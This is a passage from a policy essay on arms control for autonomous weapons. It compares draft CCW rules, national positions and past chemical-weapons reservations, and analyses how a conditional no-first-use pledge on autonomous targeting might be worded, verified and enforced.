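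The December 2025 draft requires each state to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating possible violations of the law, but it provides for no inspectors. A government accused of letting software choose a target would therefore investigate itself, and its enemy would have little reason to believe the result.

### Whether any draft is conditional

The December draft has no clause on reciprocity, withdrawal or reservations. Its first prohibition applies "in all circumstances", the phrase the Geneva Conventions use to rule out conditions. The missing clauses should not be given too much weight, though, because the experts' job was to formulate elements without deciding what kind of instrument would contain them, and clauses on joining and leaving make sense only once that is decided.

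If the result is a CCW protocol, the convention's general articles will apply to it, and they are partly conditional. Under Article 7, when one side in a war has not accepted a protocol, the states that have accepted it remain bound in their relations with each other. A state outside the protocol can gain its protection by accepting and applying it and notifying the UN. If Poland joined a protocol on autonomous weapons and Russia did not, the protocol would not restrict what Poland did to Russian forces in a war between them, unless Russia accepted and applied it. Poland would still have to obey the rest of humanitarian law.

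This is close to the Geneva Protocol's "as between themselves", but it lacks the other half of the British reservation, which released Britain if an enemy that had joined broke the rules. If a party to a CCW protocol suffered a forbidden attack, it would have to look for a right to reply in general treaty law, which protects most humanitarian rules from suspension.

Withdrawing from a protocol would not help a state much either. Article 9 requires a year's notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and a state that is at war when the year ends stays bound until the war or occupation is over. A government that expected to need the weapons in a war would have to give notice more than a year before the fighting began, and its neighbours would probably take that as a warning.

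The CCW has no article that forbids reservations. Unless a new protocol added one, a state could try to join with a reservation like Britain's of 1930. Other parties could object that the reservation defeated the protocol's purpose. They would have a strong case if it applied to rules that protect civilians, but a weaker one if it applied to a rule about how soldiers attack tanks.

A non-binding framework would need none of these clauses, because governments could qualify or abandon it in a speech. States could join more easily, but their rivals would learn little about what they will do, since joining requires them to give up so little.

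### The positions nearest to the 1925 model

China's proposal of April 2018 came closest to the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of chemical weapons but not their development. The Chinese delegation told the CCW experts that it wanted a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. It specified that the ban should cover use only, so states could go on developing them.

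The proposal was much narrower than it sounds. In a position paper that year, China said a weapon fell under its definition only if it was lethal, acted without human control throughout its mission, could not be stopped once started, killed regardless of conditions or targets, and could learn and expand its abilities beyond what people expected. Almost no army would want such a weapon. The Zaporizhzhia drone apparently could not be recalled, but nothing suggests that it was learning as it flew, so the ban would probably not have covered it. Britain, by contrast, interpreted the Geneva Protocol in 1930 broadly enough to include even tear gas.

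China also did not say its restraint would depend on other states' restraint. It proposed a treaty, and it has accepted no limits until one exists. At the September meeting, its delegate welcomed the experts' report and asked for a mutually acceptable mandate, but did not raise a ban on use again.

American policy rests on Directive 3000.09, an internal Defense Department order. The January 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials have to review many new autonomous weapons before development and again before troops receive them, although the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not forbid fully autonomous targeting or mention what an enemy does. But an enemy's use of such weapons would be an obvious example of urgent need, so the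 waiver could work a little like a reservation. Unlike a treaty, though, the directive is not a commitment to other countries. The United States can rewrite it without notifying a rival, and a rival that relied on it would have no grounds for complaint.

The United States and China have made one parallel statement. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They gave up little, since neither country is likely to want a machine to start a nuclear war, and neither offered a way to verify its commitment. The statement is still evidence that rivals can agree on a short rule about human control when the rule covers one decision that everybody can identify. Ordinary drone attacks, by contrast, involve thousands of decisions, most of them made by junior soldiers.

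Broader texts have drawn less support, even when they are non-binding. At a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed a set of principles. The United States and China declined. The United States had endorsed the texts of the two previous summits, so its change of government was probably part of the reason it declined this time.

The best-known promise outside government is the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge*. Its signatories agree not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of these weapons. The pledge is unconditional, and it commits companies and individuals rather than armies.

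| Commitment | What it restricts | Is possession allowed? | Does it lapse if an enemy breaks it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain on gas, 1930 | Use of gas | Yes | Yes |
| China's proposal, 2018 | Use of a very narrow class of weapon | Yes | No such term |
| US directive, 2023 | Design and approval of autonomous weapons | Yes | No such term, but the US can change it alone |
| US–Chinese statement, 2024 | Handing nuclear decisions to machines | Yes | No such term |
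| Experts' draft, December 2025 | Systems that cannot comply with the law, with limits on others | Not of the banned systems, apart from a few for training and countermeasures | No |
| Future of Life Institute pledge | Development, manufacture, trade and use | No | No |

None of these is a no-first-use pledge, and neither governments nor the ICRC nor the main campaign groups seem to have explicitly proposed one. Somebody may have suggested the idea in academic writing or private talks, but it has not shaped the drafts.

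There are plausible reasons for this. States that oppose a treaty mostly deny that autonomous weapons need special restraint, so they have no reason to offer any, even conditionally. States that want a treaty would see a conditional pledge as permission to build the weapons. And after Zaporizhzhia, a government that promised not to use autonomous weapons first would immediately have to say whether it thought Russia had already used them.

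### The case for a rule without conditions

The ICRC and the campaigners have not had to respond to a conditional proposal, but their reasons for wanting a ban are also reasons to oppose a conditional commitment. The ICRC's suggested wording would prohibit states "in all circumstances" from developing or using autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not risk attacking civilians, or soldiers who were wounded or trying to surrender. An enemy's earlier violation does not reduce that risk. Humanitarians often object to reciprocity on similar grounds, because retaliation harms people who had no part in the original violation.

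Its other reasons are about possession. Once armies have weapons that hunt people, police forces may start using them, and armed groups and criminals may acquire or modify them. A conditional pledge would not prevent this, because it depends on each side keeping the weapons ready.

The Future of Life Institute also warns in its pledge that a single group could too easily set off an arms race that the world lacks the technical tools to manage. If so, a promise that lapses after one violation is a poor safeguard, since almost anyone could commit one. The institute would prefer to stigmatise the weapons. India's delegate told the September meeting that states should avoid stigmatising new technologies, so the two disagree on substance as well as drafting.

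Before the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots said states should reject any mandate that aimed at less than a binding protocol, calling such a mandate "a meaningless waste of resources". Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, also called for binding rules, including bans on systems that target people or that humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control.

These arguments are stronger for weapons that target people than for weapons that attack tanks or radars, which the ICRC would permit within limits. A state that promised not to be the first to send unsupervised drones after vehicles would accept more restraint in that area than the ICRC asks for. The promise need not replace an unconditional ban on targeting people, though a government might well offer it as a substitute.

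### The fear of being bound alone

Singapore's delegate put the opposite concern most clearly. Many states regard a binding treaty as the gold standard, he said, but one without the states most capable of building and using these weapons would "hardly be considered effective". South Korea wanted all the major states in the process. India pointed out that countries face different security situations, and wanted a framework that did not hold back legitimate research. These states asked for more time or for consensus, not for a right to retaliate in kind. Consensus protects a state from being bound alone, because no state is bound until all agree.

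The Philippines replied in effect that great powers should not have the issue to themselves. Some observers and former military officials go further and want states to consider talks outside the CCW, where no single government could block a treaty. States negotiated treaties this way on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Both treaties have more than 100 members, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither. South Africa, which supports a treaty on autonomous weapons, warned against moving the talks, saying that separate forums would deepen the divisions.

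Fear of being bound alone has also led countries to leave the mine treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to withdraw in 2025 because of the threat from Russia. The treaty allows no reservations, so they could not stay on condition that Russia held back too. A promise like Britain's would have let them keep stocks of mines, but not mine their borders until Russia had used mines against them or an ally. A small country facing invasion may not be willing to wait for that. Autonomous drones could appeal to the same countries for the same reason, to stop a larger army at the start of a war.

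Making a commitment conditional would therefore help a state that is willing to hold back but does not trust its rivals. It would do little to answer Russia's objection that the weapons are useful and need no new rules. The effect is harder to judge for the United States, which opposes a treaty now but has proposed that states voluntarily share information about their own practice. A declaration about first use could start as part of that exchange, without any other state's consent.

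## A conditional commitment on autonomous targeting, clause by clause

The pledge below is an illustration, not a proposal that any government has made. It is modelled on Britain's 1930 reservation on gas, cut down to one sentence:

> We will not use weapons that select and attack people without a human decision, unless an enemy or its ally does so first.

A state that made this pledge could still build the weapons and train with them, as the Geneva Protocol allowed with gas. Unlike the Protocol, the pledge would also protect states that had not made the same promise, including any in the position of Yemen in the 1960s, which had joined no treaty.

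### What the pledge bans

The pledge covers attacks on people. It could instead cover every autonomous attack, or only those in which software searches beyond a set area and time, such as one square kilometre for 30 minutes.

| What the pledge would ban | Clarity | What an army would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Every autonomous attack | Simple to state, but mines and homing torpedoes broke it long ago | Ship defences, radar-hunting munitions and much else |
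| Autonomous attacks on people | Simple to state, harder to apply to people in vehicles | Drones that hunt soldiers after losing contact with a pilot |
| Autonomous attacks outside a set area and time | Depends on numbers the enemy cannot see | Long searches over wide areas |

Few navies would accept a ban on every autonomous attack. *Stepping back from the brink* (Sauer, 2021) gives the example of a frigate whose software is allowed to fire at incoming missiles for short periods on the open sea. Sauer considers this weapon to be under human control because people have limited in advance what it can attack and when.

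Armies would give up less under a limit on area and time, but such a limit makes a poor focal point. One square kilometre is no more obvious a limit than two, and the enemy can see where a drone struck but not how far it was allowed to search. The limit is also easy to get around, since 100 drones with a square kilometre each can search 100 square kilometres. It might have permitted the Zaporizhzhia strike, because the operators had sent the drone to one gas station.

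A ban on attacking people is the best of the three. According to Sauer, the debate about autonomous weapons began with worries about machines targeting humans, not missiles or mortar shells. Sauer's earlier article, *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* (2016), mentions the possibility of allowing autonomous weapons to attack only equipment. Sauer argues that autonomy is harder to give up than blinding lasers, which few armies needed, or landmines, which other weapons could partly replace, because it can improve almost any weapon. A ban limited to people would require armies to give up less, since it would still allow most of those improvements.

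The wording still needs work. A tank has people in it, so "attack people" could cover attacks on tanks. If missiles and crewed aircraft attacked the frigate together, its software might kill a pilot, which Sauer would accept in desperate self-defence. A narrower reading would ban only weapons whose software searches for people. Armies could accept that more easily, but it would not cover the Zaporizhzhia strike if the software was searching for propane tanks.

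"Without a human decision" is also too loose, because somebody always decides to launch the weapon. The pledge would have to require a human decision about the particular person targeted. As written, the pledge also covers anti-personnel mines, so a state would be free of its promise as soon as its enemy laid some. Scharre and Lamberth point out that the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions keep the ban simple and put the complicated exceptions into the definitions. A pledge on autonomous weapons could likewise exclude mines in its definition of the weapons it covers.

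### What would release a state

The reservations to the Geneva Protocol left each government to judge for itself whether the enemy had used gas. This would be riskier with autonomous weapons, since an attack by software can look exactly like an attack by a pilot.

One safeguard is to require several confirmed attacks. If each finding had a 10 percent chance of being wrong and the mistakes were independent, the chance that three findings were all wrong would be one in 1,000. But the mistakes probably would not be independent, because investigators who misread the software in one drone would misread it in the next two. Three attacks by different units, examined by different experts, would be much better evidence.

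An international panel could judge the evidence more fairly than the victim, but the investigations of gas attacks in Iran and Syria suggest that it would take too long. A compromise would let the victim decide, provided it published its evidence and gave the accused state ten days to answer. Waiting would lead to more deaths if the accusation was true, but the victim could still defend itself with artillery and piloted drones.

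Malfunctions are likely. Sauer cites an estimate that good software still has 0.1 to 0.5 errors per 1,000 lines of code, or 500 to 2,500 errors in a weapon with 5 million lines. Most would be harmless, but some might make a drone looking for vehicles attack people. An enemy might also cause such a mistake on purpose. Sauer notes that a little reflective tape on a stop sign can fool a self-driving car.

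If the pledge excused every malfunction, an army could call its deliberate attacks malfunctions, as German naval staff proposed to do with submarine attacks in 1939. But if it excused none, one software error could end the restraint. The pledge could instead excuse a malfunction only if the state stopped using that type of weapon until it had fixed the problem. An honest government could do without the weapon for a while, but one that was lying would have to give up the weapon it had broken its promise to use.

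The commitment needs a separate rule for drones that lose radio contact. Such a drone would be allowed to continue towards a target its pilot had already chosen, return or crash, but not to start looking for people. Without this rule, an army could use the enemy's jamming as an excuse for autonomous attacks. However, the rule gives up one of the main reasons to want such drones.

### Allies, suppliers and armed groups

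By the end of 1941, Britain could argue that gas attacks in China by Japan, Germany's ally, had released Britain from its promise to Germany. A modern pledge would have to define "ally" more carefully. The table gives one possible set of answers.

| Who used the weapon | Does this release the victim from its promise to the enemy state? |
|---|---|
| The enemy's own forces | Yes |
| A state fighting beside the enemy in the same war | Only if the enemy keeps fighting beside it after a warning |
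| The enemy's ally in a separate war | No |
| A country that supplied the weapon | No, since the supplier's own conduct elsewhere is not the enemy's |
| An armed group under the enemy's command | Yes |
| An independent armed group | No |

Warning an enemy about an offending ally gives the enemy a chance to keep its own protection, either by making the ally stop or by refusing to fight alongside it. The enemy would also have less reason to let a junior partner use the weapons on its behalf.

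Suppliers matter more with software than they did with gas, because a company that supplies targeting software may send updates throughout the war, while a country that sold gas shells could do little about them afterwards. If an update turned on autonomous attacks on people, the supplier would have taken part in the violation. The victim might then reasonably hold the supplier's government responsible if it had ordered or approved the update. Merely making a component is different, as the American company's computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone did not make the United States an ally of Russia.

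Armed groups could use such weapons without much help from a state. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, judged that a remotely controlled drone could already be made to fire on its own in response to a simple pattern. They expected crude versions to be good enough for terrorists, who would not care much about hitting the wrong people. If an attack by any group could release a state from its commitment, a group that wanted a wider war would need only one drone and a plausible link to a neighbouring government. The attacked state should therefore have to show that the enemy state directed the group. This is often hard to prove, and some governments would exploit that by using groups they could disown.

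### How large a reply, and for how long

Autonomous weapons that can obey humanitarian law are currently legal, so a state that used them in response to an enemy's violation would often only be doing what the law already allowed. The violation would give the state a wider choice of weapons, but the state would still have to spare civilians, the wounded and soldiers trying to surrender.

Britain's reservation set no limit on its retaliation. A modern pledge could allow autonomous attacks only on the offending state's soldiers and only for 30 days. The pledge would then apply again unless that state had committed another confirmed violation. A fixed period would prevent one mistake from ending restraint for the rest of the war. But the threat of such brief retaliation deters only if using the weapon first gives a state only a small advantage or the victim is likely to detect its use.

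The victim would struggle to match its reply to the offence. If it identified only one autonomous attack in ten, a one-for-one reply would leave the other nine unanswered. The enemy might also not notice the reply. Soldiers on both sides would have recognised a retaliatory British gas attack, but a soldier killed by an autonomous drone looks like one killed by any other drone. The victim would have to announce that it was retaliating, and why, for the enemy to learn anything from the reply.

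The same problem would make it harder to restore restraint. An enemy can tell that gas attacks have stopped because its hospitals stop receiving gas casualties, but it would have more trouble telling that an army has switched its drones back to human control, because the drone attacks continue. Each side could announce a date and keep sealed records of its attacks from then on, but they would have to agree to this while still at war.

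### When the reply is something a state wanted anyway

Gas warfare between Britain and Germany would probably have made the war worse for both without helping either much. The threat of retaliation was frightening because a government that broke its promise could expect to end up worse off.

Autonomous weapons may not work this way. Suppose two countries, North and South, each launch 100 piloted drones a day. North has better jammers and stops 80 of South's drones, while South stops only 20 of North's. If both switched to drones that need no radio link, and nothing else stopped them, all 100 of each country's drones would get through.

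| | Drones that get through with pilots | Drones that get through without a radio link |
|---|---|---|
| North | 80 | 100 |
| South | 20 | 100 |

If both countries used autonomous weapons, South would have five times as many successful attacks and North only a quarter more. South might therefore prefer that war to one in which neither used them. In that case, North's threat to reply in kind would not deter South, however good North was at detecting violations, so the threat is weakest against the country with the most to gain from breaking the promise.

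Real differences would be less extreme. Armies can use optical fibres to defeat jamming, and nets or guns to stop drones. Software makes mistakes, and a pilot who marks a target before the link fails can get much of the benefit without breaking the pledge. But the example holds as long as one side suffers much more from jamming than the other, whatever the exact numbers.

Altmann and Sauer give further reasons why a state might want to use autonomous weapons first. The weapons put fewer of its own soldiers at risk and can be cheap, and large swarms are hard to defend against because they can attack from many directions at once. The state keeps these advantages even if the enemy replies in kind, although it may then have to defend against a swarm itself.

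A state that wants to use the weapons has an incentive to find a violation that would release it from its pledge. It could exaggerate a doubtful incident or treat a malfunction as deliberate. Britain and Germany had little reason to do this with gas, since neither was eager to start a gas war. Churchill's interest in using gas in 1940 and 1944 shows that this could change when a leader thought gas might be useful.

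Robert Work, then the American deputy defence secretary, came close to stating a conditional commitment in March 2016. He said that the United States would not let machines decide to kill, except where events move faster than people can react, as in electronic warfare. But he added that a rival might be more willing to do so, in which case "we'll have to make decisions on how we can best compete" (quoted by Sauer). He meant that the United States might need the same weapons to keep up, not that it would punish the rival. A rival could infer that its advantage might not last, but not that it would regret having started.

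The threat of a reply in kind can still deter a state that would lose more than it gained if both sides used the weapons. North is in this position, because autonomous drones would make its jammers useless. So is an army that plans to attack on foot across open ground, if the enemy can stay in bunkers. Drones that hunt soldiers would make it harder for either side to move, which would probably hurt the attacker more. But the roles can change during a war, and an army that goes on the defensive may lose its reason for restraint.

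Uncertainty can also help. German leaders wrongly believed that the Allies had nerve agents, which probably made them more cautious. A government that doesn't know how good its enemy's autonomous weapons are may avoid provoking their use. But governments can also be too optimistic. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes a common pattern in which people first expect too much of a new technology, then trust it too little after it disappoints them, and finally learn what it can do. In the first stage, each side may think its own autonomous weapons are better, and both could then want a war fought with them.

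Retaliation might also frighten leaders more if it could reach them personally. Altmann and Sauer warn that small autonomous drones could assassinate political and military leaders. That threat would partly solve the problem that the people who order an attack seldom suffer the retaliation, but it would be dangerous because a leader who fears assassination has a reason to strike first.

Other kinds of reply avoid the main problem because they need not give the violator the war it wanted. Other countries could impose sanctions, cut off supplies of chips, or give the victim longer-range weapons. The earlier repeated game gives a rough idea of how severe these penalties would have to be. Suppose that each period restraint is worth 3 points to South, mutual use 4, and using the weapon alone 5, and that South gives each period 90 percent of the weight of the one before. A penalty of less than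 1 point per period would not deter South, which would still prefer mutual use to restraint even with the penalty. A lasting penalty would have to be about 1.2 points per period if detection is certain, and 1.9 points if the chance of detection is one in four.

Such threats have a mixed record. The American warning to Iraq in 1991 may have helped prevent the use of gas, but sanctions have not stopped the reported use of tear gas in Ukraine. Responding in a different way is also less clear than responding in kind, and it can widen the war.

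The biggest difficulty is finding a threat that the victim is not already carrying out. A country fighting for its survival is probably bombing the enemy's drone factories anyway, so it cannot use that as a threat. Countries outside the war usually have more left to threaten but less reason to act, as Ethiopia found in 1935. A commitment on autonomous weapons would therefore depend more on outsiders than the restraint between Britain and Germany did. If outsiders agreed on penalties before a war, a state thinking of breaking its pledge would have more reason to believe they would impose them.

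### One software setting away

During the Second World War, governments could keep gas in central stores, far from the soldiers who might use it. Moving it to the front took time and sometimes revealed the plan. Autonomous targeting, by contrast, may already be installed in the drones at the front. Altmann and Sauer write that the difference between a remotely controlled weapon and an autonomous one may be little more than "a checkbox" on a screen.

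A soldier who is losing a battle could tick that box without asking anyone. The enemy would not know whether the government had ordered the attack, and in past wars unauthorised violations have made such limits harder to keep. A government could also switch thousands of drones to autonomous targeting at once. Its enemy might get no warning, whereas preparing a large gas attack could have involved moving shells and handing out protective clothing.

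Readiness to retaliate can also support restraint. Britain's threat was weak for the first two years of the war because Britain had too little gas. A country with autonomous software already in its drones could reply within hours, which would leave the first user little time to benefit. But the victim would have to detect the violation first, and if that took weeks, the ability to reply quickly would not deter much.

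Governments could try to recreate the central store. They could leave the software for attacking people out of drones at the front, or lock it with a code that only the defence ministry holds. Horowitz argues that leaders generally want to control escalation and keep their freedom to act, so they would have reasons of their own to accept such a lock. The lock would prevent many unauthorised attacks, but it would also slow the government's reply, and the enemy could not easily check that it existed.

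The type of government may also matter. Horowitz suggests that autocrats who distrust their soldiers may like robotic forces because a few loyal people can run them from central command posts. Such a government might find it easier to stop unauthorised attacks, but it would also have an extra reason to want autonomous weapons and perhaps less reason to fear public opinion about their use.

### Speed and crises

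Altmann and Sauer worry most about both sides having autonomous weapons close together. Suppose two rival swarms are patrolling near each other during a crisis, and a sensor on one drone mistakes a flash of sunlight for a rocket launch. The swarm may be destroyed if its software waits for a person to check, so the programmers have set it to counterattack at once. The other swarm's software detects a real attack and responds, so the two countries could be fighting before anyone has decided to fight.

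Neither country can test for this in advance, because neither has the other's software. Altmann and Sauer point to similar accidents in business. In April 2011 the pricing programs of two booksellers on Amazon kept reacting to each other until a biology textbook cost $23.7 million. In May 2010 computerised trading played an essential part in a sudden crash on the New York Stock Exchange. Battlefields lack the automatic "circuit breakers" that the exchange had for suspending trading (Foreign Policy, 2018).

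People have acted as circuit breakers before. When a Soviet warning system reported an American nuclear attack in 1983, Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly reported a malfunction. Altmann and Sauer note that warnings of a missile attack in the Cold War left 10 to 30 minutes to check for mistakes. Two swarms close to each other might leave less than a second for such checks.

Horowitz accepts that speed could be dangerous, especially if fear of a quick defeat in a conventional war leads a government to let local commanders use nuclear weapons. But he doubts governments will be that careless, because armed forces test their weapons to make sure they work, leaders want to decide for themselves whether to escalate, and countries with nuclear weapons already have plans for losing a conventional war. Faster software could even give people more time to think, if it detected an attack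 sooner. Horowitz stresses that nobody yet has the evidence to settle how AI affects the risk of nuclear war.

The comparison with financial markets also has limits. A computer can sell shares in a fraction of a second, but a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour needs six minutes to cover 10 kilometres. Software can start a fight quickly, but people will often have time to stop it from spreading. Altmann and Sauer agree that their mechanism doesn't apply when only one side has autonomous weapons.

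Careful testing guards well against weapons that fail on their own, but less well against weapons that work as designed and react badly to each other. No known war has started this way. The danger still seems serious enough to plan for, particularly where forces are close together, but not certain enough to assume that every autonomous weapon makes war more likely.

The speed of autonomous weapons can both strengthen and weaken a conditional pledge. If leaders believe that a war between such weapons could get out of control, the threat of a reply in kind becomes more frightening, and even the side with better weapons has a reason to avoid war. But speed also makes accidental violations more likely and leaves less time to judge them. The pledge should therefore allow only a named political leader to declare the state released from it, and no weapon should be able to switch its own settings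 in response to a violation it detects.

A ban on attacking people would not prevent the clash between the two swarms, because each would be attacking machines. It deals with the moral objection to autonomous weapons better than with the danger of a sudden war. Preventing such a war would take a different promise, probably one limited to a much narrower setting.

### Where a narrower pledge might work better

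Nuclear forces are the most important case. Two states could promise not to use autonomous weapons against each other's nuclear submarines, missile launchers or command systems. Altmann and Sauer consider a similar agreement but think states with such weapons would be unlikely to accept it, because they would lose too much military capability.

It is uncertain how much they would lose. Sauer describes Sea Hunter, an uncrewed ship the United States developed to find and follow submarines, and argues that such ships could create distrust even if they never threatened a whole submarine fleet. Horowitz is more sceptical of the threat. To destroy an enemy's mobile missiles, a state would have to track them all and hit them at the same time, before they moved. At sea, it would need an enormous number of sensors and better batteries and communications.

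A conditional pledge would work poorly here. The danger comes largely from following submarines in peacetime, which a promise about attacks would still allow. If one state attacked the other's nuclear forces, permission to reply with autonomous weapons would be of little use to the victim, which would be deciding whether to launch its remaining missiles. An unconditional promise not to attack nuclear forces by any means would make more sense, because a submarine's crew would be just as alarmed if a person had chosen the target.

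A state's confidence in its nuclear forces may restrain automation more than a pledge would. Horowitz argues that a state that is sure it could retaliate after a nuclear attack has less need to take risks with AI, while countries that feel vulnerable, perhaps North Korea or Pakistan, may be more tempted to automate. The states with most to fear from autonomous attacks on their nuclear forces would therefore gain most from their rivals' restraint, but they may be the least willing to accept limits on their own automation.

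Two neighbours with few autonomous weapons would find a conditional pledge easier. They would give up little that their armies already relied on, and a new kind of attack would stand out more than it does among the thousands of drone strikes in Ukraine. Scharre and Lamberth find that agreements are easier when fewer countries have to join, and that bans on taking weapons to new places, such as Antarctica and the moon, worked where the limit was obvious and the weapons would have had little military value. Neighbours could still get the software quickly from a supplier, and a country with a stronger rival on another border might not want to promise anything. But the pledge would give them time to make rules before either army depended on the weapons.

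Encounters at sea look even more promising. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for encounters between their warships and aircraft. Horowitz suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement modeled on it, under which states would share information about the AI-enabled systems they deploy. It could build on existing talks between the United States and China about maritime incidents.

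States could add a promise that their uncrewed ships will not be the first to fire on a crewed ship. Any such first shot would break the promise, whether a person or software fired it, so no one would need to establish who chose the target. Navies would give up little in peacetime, and they could still defend themselves against missiles. Most encounters involve few enough ships for both sides to know which one fired, although a torpedo would be harder to trace. The promise's main purpose would be to stop a mistake at sea from starting a war, and it might not survive a war any better than the submarine rules did.
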